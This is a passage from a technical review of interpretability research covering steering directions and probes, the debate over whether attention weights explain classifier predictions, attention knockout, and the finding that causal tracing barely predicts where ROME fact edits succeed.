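| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the strongest direction had a clear effect, and removing it prevented about a quarter of the reversals. The direction in the smallest model had passed a test against shuffled labels, so a statistically significant signal isn't enough to establish a causal effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance.

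Three models give limited support for that conclusion. The interval for the smallest model includes −4.8, so the data don't show that its direction mattered less than the strongest one. Qwen2.5-14B passed the threshold with 0.720 and would have been a useful fourth case, but they had reached their spending limit and did not run the ablation. They also compared directions in different models, so something other than AUROC might explain the results. Still, the strongest direction is evidence that a readable signal can be a cause. The experiment also avoids the gap between a filter and its pattern, because it used the mean difference for both detection and removal.

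In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looks for a better predictor than a trained probe. Billa uses the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the model's last activation into a score for every word. The layer's linear accuracy is how often the highest-scoring word is the correct answer. Measuring it requires no training, so it can't pick up a correlate that only a trained classifier would find.

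Billa tested 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, in five models. For each family, Billa steered with the mean difference and recorded the largest increase in the probability of the target word. The rank correlation between this increase and the family's highest linear accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.91 in every model. Prompts about continents had a linear accuracy of 0.70, and steering raised the target word's probability by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts about whether numbers were odd or even typically had a linear accuracy below 0.05, and steering raised the probability by less than 0.01.

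Steering adds a vector to the activation, which the output matrix converts into changes in the word scores. Linear accuracy is high when the concept already lines up with the right words in that matrix, so linear accuracy and the effect of steering are closely related by construction. Concepts where both are near zero also raise the correlation. Among families with a linear accuracy above 0.1, it fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the three other models. The tests cover only single-token answers, so they are weak evidence about broader behaviour such as honesty.

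The method also helps choose a layer. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and a common rule of thumb is to steer in the middle. Steering towards "Paris" at layer 13 had no effect, but steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Linear accuracy was zero at layer 13 and 0.20 at layer 22.

### A probe that succeeds at every layer

For comparison, Billa trained ordinary probes on the same model. They classified the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer from 0 to 25, but steering in the early layers didn't change the probability of the target word. Probes that succeed at every layer can't show where a concept affects the output, because their accuracy is nearly the same whether or not steering works at that layer.

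Intervening at one layer at a time can show where a direction affects a model's performance. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Chameleon-7B, which handles text and images as tokens from one shared vocabulary. They subtracted the average vector of the image tokens from that of the text tokens, and removed the resulting direction while the model solved text-only problems. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task about following written directions, and raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions such as "true and not false". None of 101 random directions matched the effect. Removing the same direction at layer 20 changed accuracy on the written directions task by 0.8 points.

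Zhang and colleagues report that a probe for this direction was most accurate at the layer where removing it did the most harm. Probe accuracy would therefore have picked the right layer here, but confirming that required the removals. In BAGEL, a model with separate pathways for understanding and generating images, they found a direction in the understanding pathway that gave 73% probe accuracy, but removing it did not hurt performance on spatial problems more than on logical ones.

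Even the removals in Chameleon show less than they seem to about where the model computes or uses the information. The direction comes from the model's input vectors, so its importance at layer 5 doesn't mean that layer 5 computes it. By layer 20, the activations varied less along this direction than along a random one, so removing it took away almost nothing. The model could still have been using the same information along a different direction.

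## Attention weights read as explanations

Researchers fit probes and steering directions from outside the network, so the network may not use them. An attention weight is a more plausible explanation of an output, because the network computes the weight itself and multiplies by it when producing that output. From about 2015, many papers on language processing presented attention weights as if they were the reason for a prediction. Researchers began to test that interpretation in 2019, and the resulting dispute was partly about experiments and partly about what counts as an explanation.

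### From a weighted sum to a heat map

Most of the dispute concerned text classifiers much smaller than today's language models. Suppose one has to judge whether a film review is positive. It turns each word into a vector, and a recurrent network, usually an LSTM, reads these vectors in both directions. This gives every word t a new vector h_t, which also contains information about the words around it. An attention layer then scores each vector, using learned parameters v, W and b:

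e_t = vᵀ tanh(Wh_t + b)

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

α_t = exp(e_t) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Finally, the classifier adds the vectors together in these proportions and computes the probability that the review is positive:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σ α_t h_t) = σ(Σ α_t (θ · h_t))

Here θ is another learned vector, and σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The right-hand form shows that two numbers determine a word's contribution. Its weight α_t sets its share of the sum. The number θ·h_t, which we can call its verdict, sets how strongly its vector counts for or against a positive review. Here is an invented example with three words:

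| Word | Attention score | Attention weight | Verdict | Weight × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0 | 0.20 | −2 | −0.4 |
| a | 0.4 | 0.30 | −4 | −1.2 |
| waste | 0.9 | 0.50 | −6 | −3.0 |

The products add up to −4.6, and σ(−4.6) is 0.01, so the classifier gives a 99% probability that the review is negative. "What" and "a" have negative verdicts because the recurrent network has mixed some information from "waste" into their vectors.

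A heat map shades each word by its weight, so "waste" would be the darkest, but it leaves out the verdicts. If the verdict of "waste" were zero, its weight of 0.5 would contribute nothing to the output. People read heat maps as explanations partly because the classifier's last step receives only the weighted sum from the review, and the weights are the words' shares of that sum. Attention had also produced sensible heat maps in machine translation, where each translated word often had its highest weights on the words it translated.

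### Correlated, shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained recurrent classifiers with attention on seven binary classification tasks, including sentiment, news topics and diagnoses from hospital discharge summaries, and also covered question answering and natural language inference.

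They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One ranked words by gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a word's input changes. The other used leave-one-out, which deletes a word, reruns the whole classifier and records how far the output moves. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. A τ of 0.36 therefore means that 68% of pairs agree.

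| Task and predicted class | Average τ with gradients | Average τ with leave-one-out | Texts with a significant gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of anemia, chronic | 0.50 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Full film reviews, negative | 0.36 | 0.33 | 99% |
| Single review sentences, negative | 0.31 | 0.27 | 42% |
| Diabetes, present | 0.31 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.19 | 0.15 | 95% |
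| Hockey or baseball, baseball | 0.18 | 0.08 | 61% |

Jain and Wallace concluded that attention agrees only weakly with other measures of word importance, but its correlation with gradients was statistically significant for more than half of the texts in 17 of the 21 combinations of task and class. Their correlation measure, Kendall's τ, also counts every pair of words equally. A discharge summary in their data has around 2,000 words, so most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter, and the order of those words is little evidence of whether attention found the important ones.

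For the other property, they kept the vectors h_t fixed and shuffled the weights among them, 100 times for each text. In one negative review, attention was concentrated on "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time", and the classifier gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006. In every data set, shuffling barely changed the prediction for many texts, even when one word had a large weight. The clearest exception was the positive class in the diabetes task. A few words such as "diabetic" nearly determine the label there, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction considerably.

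They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, α′) = ½KL(α‖m) + ½KL(α′‖m), where m is the average of α and α′

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is zero when they are identical and 0.69 when no word has weight in both. For a large number of texts, Jain and Wallace found alternative weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to this maximum, yet the model's prediction barely changed. In a negative movie review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and the model's output was still 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction, so showing a reader either heat map would be misleading.

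In the invented example, such weights are easy to find because "a" already contains some of the information from "waste". The prediction depends only on the total, −4.6. The weights 0, 0.7 and 0.3 also give −2.8 − 1.8 = −4.6, but the heat map now highlights "a". Jain and Wallace's intervention on the weights shows that the original weights were not necessary for the prediction, but it doesn't change what happened in the original run, where "waste" supplied 3.0 of the 4.6. Similarly, an attention head can produce a result without being necessary for it, if backup heads take over when a researcher disables it.

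### Removing the sentences with the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that an attention weight shows how much its own vector matters to the rest of the model, whatever earlier layers had mixed into that vector. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers chose among five or ten topics or ratings. In the main experiment, the last attention layer assigned weights to the sentences of a document.

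Removing the sentence with the highest weight left the decision unchanged in about 86% to 91% of documents, depending on the data set. Serrano and Smith suggested that several sentences often carry the same signal, so any one of them is enough to identify, say, a question about sports. In the invented example, removing "waste" leaves weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on the other two words. The total becomes −3.2 and the probability of a positive review rises from 0.01 to 0.04, so the model still classifies the review as negative. The weights in the study were informative, though. In 8% to 12% of documents, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing a random sentence did not, while the reverse happened in only 1% to 3%.

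They also removed items one by one, from highest weight to lowest, until the decision changed, and compared this with other orders. If attention identified what mattered most, its order should need the fewest removals. Ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often needed fewer. In every model where a recurrent or convolutional layer had mixed context into the vectors, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did.

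In models without a layer that mixes information between words, attention did at least as well as the gradients. The mixing therefore seems to account for much of the problem, though multiplying attention by the gradients often did better still.

Later accounts have stated these findings more strongly. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures", whereas Serrano and Smith themselves concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

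### Four replies

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation experiments but objected to the shuffled and adversarial weights. They proposed four tests, each checking an assumption behind that part of the argument, and ran them on six of the two-way classification tasks.

Using these tasks assumes that the classifiers need attention. To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each classifier with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

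| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

They dropped the two news tasks because shuffling the weights can't do much harm in a model that hardly needs them. They kept the review sentences as a borderline case, although equal weights reduced performance about as much there as in the sports task. The same result also counts against the practice they were defending. If a classifier does nearly as well with equal weights, we can't learn much about why it is accurate from a heat map of its learned weights.

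Jain and Wallace also treated a large difference between original and adversarial weights as remarkable. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model from eight random starting points to find out how much the weights vary without adversarial training. On single sentences from reviews, the weights barely changed from one model to the next, so a large adversarial difference there is unusual. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, ordinary training already produced very different weights, so a large adversarial difference is less remarkable.

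If the attention weights were arbitrary, they should be useless outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore froze the LSTM's attention weights and used them in a simpler classifier, an MLP that processes each word without its neighbours. On all four remaining tasks, this classifier did better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights learned in its own training. On diabetes, its F1 score was 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with its own and 0.753 with the LSTM's.

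Their last objection was that no trained model had ever produced Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. An LSTM computes its weights from the vectors h_t, and training adjusts all the parts together. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, which let them choose perhaps 179 numbers to match a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention, by minimising

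TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ‖α_b)

Here a is the adversary and b the original model, TVD is the total variation distance between their predictions, and a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. With λ at 0.001, they also gave the adversary's weights to the word-by-word classifier:

| Task | Original LSTM, F1 | Adversarial LSTM, F1 | JSD between their weights | Word-by-word classifier with original weights | The same with adversarial weights | The same with equal weights |
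|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.404 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.873 |
| Single review sentences | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.812 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.863 |

On film reviews, an adversarial model performs as well as the original with almost entirely different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated how easy it is. On the diabetes task, the adversary matched the original's F1 score up to an attention divergence of about 0.41, after which its score began to fall.

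Wiegreffe and Pinter gave more importance to the poor results of the adversarial weights in the word-by-word classifier, taking them as evidence that the original attention had learned something meaningful. But this test seems to measure something other than what the LSTM used. The adversarial LSTM scored 0.905 on film reviews, while the word-by-word classifier scored only 0.700 with the same weights. The most likely explanation is that the LSTM's recurrent layer had moved the useful information to other words' vectors, where a classifier that sees each word alone can't find it. The original weights do point to words that are informative in themselves, but that is a correlation between the weights and the data, and a model could have it without depending on those words.

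### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Jain and Wallace assumed that if two different attention heat maps fit the same prediction, neither explains it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers one explanation, not necessarily the only one. Whether that reply works depends on what the reader wants from an explanation.

An explanation is plausible if it seems reasonable to the person who receives it, and faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its output. Plausible explanations need not be unique, since several can fit the same event, and the proper way to test plausibility is to ask people. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, reports that Vashishth and colleagues did this in 2019. They asked judges whether the three words with the highest attention weights were relevant to the prediction, using 200 examples,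 and the judges agreed closely with one another (Cohen's κ above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

A persuasive explanation can still hide what the model does. Bibal and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained classifiers on gender-biased data in which pronouns helped predict the answer. An extra term in the training objective penalised attention to the pronouns. The classifiers still relied on the pronouns, but these no longer stood out in the attention heat maps, so users wrongly believed the models were unbiased. Anyone who uses attention to check a model for bias therefore needs a faithful explanation.

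Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that it is reasonable to expect a faithful explanation to be unique, but their trained adversary tests something different from Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. According to Bibal and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about faithfulness. Jain and Wallace assumed that similar decisions should have similar explanations, while Wiegreffe and Pinter focused more on how a trained model behaves as a whole.

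Uniqueness matters less if the claim is about interventions. Two words can each be sufficient for a prediction, so a faithful account might name both. But each experiment on a given model and text, such as deleting "waste" from the review or cutting its connection to the weighted sum, must have a definite outcome. These two interventions can give different results, because cutting the connection leaves traces of "waste" in the neighbouring vectors, whereas deleting the word and rerunning the classifier removes them.

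### Vectors that already mix words

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the dispute focused on the wrong tool. Most researchers who showed heat maps wanted to tell a model developer which input words mattered most, and other methods exist for that purpose. Gradient × input, for example, multiplies the gradient at each word by the word's vector. Such methods follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe a single step in the middle, after the recurrent layer has mixed information from different words. Bastings and Filippova saw no compelling reason to use attention for this goal, but they accepted that its role in a model deserves study for its own sake.

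Bibal and colleagues gave two answers. First, a model learns attention anyway to improve its performance, so it would be convenient if the weights also served as explanations. Second, the dispute had already led researchers to develop more faithful kinds of attention. Bastings and Filippova themselves listed problems with the alternatives. Some gradient methods give unintuitive results. Methods that delete words may feed the model text unlike anything in its training, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because the word was important.

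Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, measured the effect of mixing directly. They trained an adversary in the same way as Wiegreffe and Pinter, but with a bounded objective that has no λ, and divided the change in predictions by the change in attention, after scaling both to run from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means that attention can move almost anywhere without affecting the output. They ran this with an LSTM and with an encoder that processes each word alone:

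| Data | LSTM | Each word alone |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial texts with 1 informative word | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Artificial texts with 10 informative words | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Artificial texts where 75% of words are informative | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Full film reviews | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Their example is the sentence "football is life", which a classifier has to label as being about sports. An encoder that processes each word alone keeps the evidence in "football". An LSTM can move it to "is", and attention can then concentrate there without reducing accuracy. The middle rows show another way for attention to be unfaithful. When most words are informative, the weights can shift freely among them, even if the encoder doesn't mix information between words.

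The task also matters. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues compared tasks with one input text to tasks with two, such as translation or inference between sentences. Attention behaves like a simple gate in single-text tasks, but in two-text tasks, altering the learned weights seriously harms performance, and the weights agree with other measures of importance. Most experiments on both sides of the dispute used single texts, so their results may not carry over to models that rely more on attention.

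Grimsley and colleagues argued on philosophical grounds in 2020 that attention weights can't be causal explanations, because nobody can change them while holding everything else in the network fixed. But Jain and Wallace did this in their small classifiers, changing the weights while keeping the vectors h_t and the final layer fixed. They could not, though, preserve the fit between parts that had been trained together. Weights that the model would never produce are a problem mainly when the output changes, because the unusual weights might have caused the change. They are a less plausible explanation for an output that stays the same.

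### Attention in transformers

A transformer has many attention layers, each with several heads, so there is no single heat map. Researchers often average the weights, which is unreliable. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a question about a football player's field goals for which one head's weights were concentrated on the three distances in the answer, while two other heads' weights were on apparently unrelated parts of the text.

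Instead of averaging, they gave each head its own coefficient. A piece of the text, such as a sentence, gets the score

score(s) = Σ θ_ℓh · A_ℓh(s)

where A_ℓh(s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to s while the model writes its answer. To set the coefficients, they deleted random parts of many texts, measured how the probability of the original answer changed, and fitted θ to predict these changes. The resulting scores were about as accurate as those from methods that delete parts of every new text, at a fraction of the cost. Attention weights can therefore be good predictors of influence once experiments have shown which heads to trust. Even so, a large coefficient doesn't show that a head transmits the influence. It may attend to the same words as another head that does.

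In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights in language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. In the three models they compared, average attention was 82% to 92% lower at a distance of 80 tokens than at 5. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help to relay information over long distances. If so, more attention to these tokens should help the model predict the next word. They added a constant to the tokens' attention scores before the softmax in every head, which raised average attention to them by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA. In OPT-1.3B, predictions improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones. A larger LLaMA model did worse, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

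The null results are weaker evidence at longer distances, because Dangal and Shakya had checked the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens. They also tested how well models could retrieve a name mentioned 80 tokens earlier, and OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the LLaMA model of similar size. This seems to be what fading attention would predict, since attention faded less in OPT than in LLaMA, but they present it as the opposite. Inserting a comma at a clause boundary helped, while extra attention to existing tokens did not. They attribute the comma's effect to the new vector it adds, but the comparison is flawed because they inserted the control words at random positions.

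Input positions that receive little attention can also have large effects. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a transformer trained on a number-theory task and found that the positions for the primes 11 and 13 received the most attention. In activation patching, however, the position for 31 had the largest effect, although its attention weight was below 0.01 in the head the paper lists, and the position for 11 was not among the top ten. The attention weights correctly indicated that primes mattered, but did not show which primes mattered most.

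### Cutting a connection

A researcher can test whether a model needs the information that one token takes from another by cutting the connection between them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) called this attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. As in the bracket-matching experiment, they set the score between the two tokens to minus infinity, here in every head of a layer. In a classifier with one attention layer, this is the same as Serrano and Smith's method of removing a weight and rescaling the rest.

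Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and GPT-J complete with "Apple". They stopped the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music"), nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The last token therefore takes in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject. Attention weights alone could show when the last token attends to each, but not whether the answer depends on that attention.

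A knockout measures what the output loses without a connection, while an attention weight measures only the connection's share of an average. Removing a connection with a large weight may have little effect, because later layers ignore the vector it brings in or other heads can make up for its loss. A connection with a small weight may still bring in a vector with a large effect. In the bracket-matching transformers, the weights happened to be a good guide to the connection that mattered.

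A token can still receive information indirectly after one of its attention connections is cut. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images, and stopped the final token from attending to the question in every text layer. When the question came after the image, accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532, because the tokens between the question and the final position could still attend to the question and pass its content on. The small drop therefore measures what the final token gains by reading the question directly, and doesn't mean that the model could do without the question. When the question came first, the same cut made no difference, because the final token was reading the image instead.

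A knockout can also disrupt more than its target. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's runs with and without a reference value, then blocked attention to that value across a band of layers. If the blocked connections only delivered the value, the knockout could at most cancel the difference between the two kinds of run. In one case, its effect was 3.41 times as large as that difference, so it must have disrupted something else as well. *Thought Anchors* (2025), which suppressed attention to individual sentences in language models' written reasoning, lists a related limitation, that the model has to process information unlike its training data.

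Both problems call for a comparison with other cuts. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) first identifies heads that seem to link an item in a scenario to the cultural identity associated with it, and calls them "correlational candidates." It then cuts their connection from that identity to the item. As a control that is just as unnatural for the model, it cuts the connection from a different identity to the same item.

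## Causal tracing and where factual edits succeed

An attention knockout removes information from a run and measures what the output loses, whereas causal tracing restores information. The researcher corrupts the input until the model loses the answer, then restores one clean activation at a time and checks which ones bring the answer back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-style language models store facts. They concluded from their traces that the weights of middle MLP layers store facts, and built a method that rewrites a fact by changing one such layer.

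The editing method works well. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact and found that the layers where tracing locates a fact barely predict where an edit will succeed.

### Clean, noised and restored runs

Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs it three times.

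1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual. The researcher saves every activation and notes the probability of the correct answer o, written P(o).
2. In the noised run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), so that the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about. The probability of the answer falls to P\*(o).
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher resets one activation h to its clean value and lets the model compute the rest.

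The indirect effect of h is the probability that comes back:

IE(h) = P\*(o | h restored) − P\*(o)

This is activation patching in the restoring direction, so it tests sufficiency and not necessity.

Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, already predicted correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream recovered much of the lost probability at two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the drop.

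They restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs to find out which were responsible. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Ten layers are about a fifth of the model, so this kind of trace can identify a region but not a single layer.

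"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports an experiment that restored a hidden state at the subject's last token while freezing the MLP outputs at that token at their noised values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention made no comparable difference. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to turn information about the subject into something that later layers use to answer.

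Some cases differ from the averages. When the model names the maker of "Windows Media Player", restoring activations has the largest effect at "Windows", not at the last token of the name.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

From these traces, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs facts the model has memorised about it, and that attention in the higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the last token. They tested this by trying to overwrite a fact with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

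An MLP layer first turns its input into a long vector k, and then a matrix W turns k into the output Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which k is the key and Wk the value. Making a model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key. ROME generates 50 short random texts, puts "Space Needle" after each, and averages k at the subject's last token. The average is k\*.
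2. Find the new value. Gradient descent searches for a vector v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to the way the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k\* now produces v\*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary, and the edit uses its inverse to limit damage to other stored associations. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, the edit adds (k\*·k)(v\* − Wk\*) to the layer's output for any key k. The output for the Space Needle's key changes by the full v\* − Wk\*, while the output for any key perpendicular to k\* stays the same.

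On 7,500 false facts from the CounterFact data set, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer to the old one in essentially every case, and on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, such as other landmarks in the same city, the model preferred the old answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Other methods either generalised poorly to new wordings or changed the answers for many more of the similar subjects.

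Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18, close to where the average trace had peaked. They took this as evidence that they had an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how". A later method, MEMIT, extends ROME to many facts at once by spreading the change over several neighbouring layers.

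### Carried, stored, editable

The argument from a trace to an edit rests on three premises:

1. Restoring these layers brings the answer back, so they carry the fact while the model answers.
2. Layers that carry a fact store it in their weights.
3. The weights that store a fact are the best ones to change in order to replace it.

Causal tracing is direct evidence only for the first link in the chain. Average tracing effects and average edit success peak at about the same layers, but this doesn't establish the whole chain, because averages can coincide when individual facts don't. Suppose half of all facts have their strongest trace at layer 4 and half at layer 8, while every edit works best at layer 6. The average trace location would also be layer 6, but knowing where a particular fact was traced would not help anyone choose a layer for editing it.

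Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a trace could at most identify a suitable range of layers, and there would be no reason to prefer the layer where the trace peaks.

### Testing 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues tested the connection between causal tracing and edit success separately for each fact. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and a tenth of CounterFact. They kept the 652 facts (32.6%) that GPT-J completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT had succeeded by editing layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their strongest trace at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

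For each fact and layer, they restored five neighbouring MLP outputs and took the largest effect at any token. They expressed it as a fraction of the loss, so that 0 means the restoration did nothing and 1 means it brought back the full original probability. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, starting from the unedited model each time, and computed a rewrite score:

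rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises p from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

If the three premises held, facts with a stronger trace at layer 6, ROME's default layer for this model, should have been easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at that layer was −0.13, which is statistically significant but in the opposite direction. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

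They also fitted regressions to the rewrite scores from edits at all layers. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance by itself, and the tracing effect by itself explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

To address the objection that facts might be spread so thinly over the layers that every edit hits part of the fact, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three other layers had at least half the effect of the strongest layer. Layer explained 92.7% of the variance, and adding the trace raised this to 92.9%. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, with a second data set, with ten-layer windows, with traces taken only at the last subject token, and when they located facts by setting clean MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

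### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing uses a noised prompt and tests what recovers the true answer, whereas the standard edit uses a clean prompt and is meant to produce a false answer. Hase and colleagues call this edit error injection, and they designed four other editing problems to be closer to tracing. In their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the true answer is "Spain" and error injection is meant to produce "Sweden".

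- Tracing reversal trains the model to give, on the clean prompt, the answer that it gave on the noised one.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain". They used 489 facts here, leaving out those whose probability was already below 0.02.
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as in tracing, and trains the model to answer "Spain" anyway.

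Fact forcing has no practical use, but its input, target and objective all match those of tracing.

Besides ROME and MEMIT, they used constrained fine-tuning, which adjusts a layer's weights by gradient descent while limiting how much any weight can change. They applied it to one layer and to five neighbouring layers, and also spread MEMIT's edits over five. The five-layer edits could therefore change exactly the layers that tracing had restored.

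The table gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score explained by layer alone, then by layer and tracing effect together.

| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 75.6 → 75.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 | 94.7 → 94.8 | 67.7 → 67.8 |
| Tracing reversal | 6.7 → 6.7 | 75.1 → 75.2 | 29.4 → 31.0 | 21.2 → 21.8 |
| Fact erasure | 64.3 → 64.6 | 69.8 → 70.0 | 85.7 → 85.8 | 92.5 → 92.5 |
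| Fact amplification | 38.3 → 39.3 | 42.4 → 43.6 | 88.0 → 88.0 | 90.5 → 90.6 |
| Fact forcing | 69.7 → 72.4 | 63.4 → 66.6 | 42.2 → 42.5 | 34.5 → 35.4 |

Tracing helped most with fine-tuning on the fact-forcing task, where it added 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 for five. At many layers, facts with stronger traces were noticeably easier to edit. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noised input, since changing only the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, had made little difference. But the noise can't be the whole explanation, because ROME and MEMIT used the same noised input and gained only 0.3 and 0.9 points. Even with fine-tuning, choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than following the traces.

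Perhaps the most surprising result is that tracing added at most 0.3 points for erasure. If tracing showed which weights hold a fact, it ought to help with deleting that fact.

### How much was there to explain?

The 94.7% figure overstates what Hase and colleagues learned about layers. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. Because nearly every edit succeeded, edit success varied too little between facts for causal tracing to predict much.

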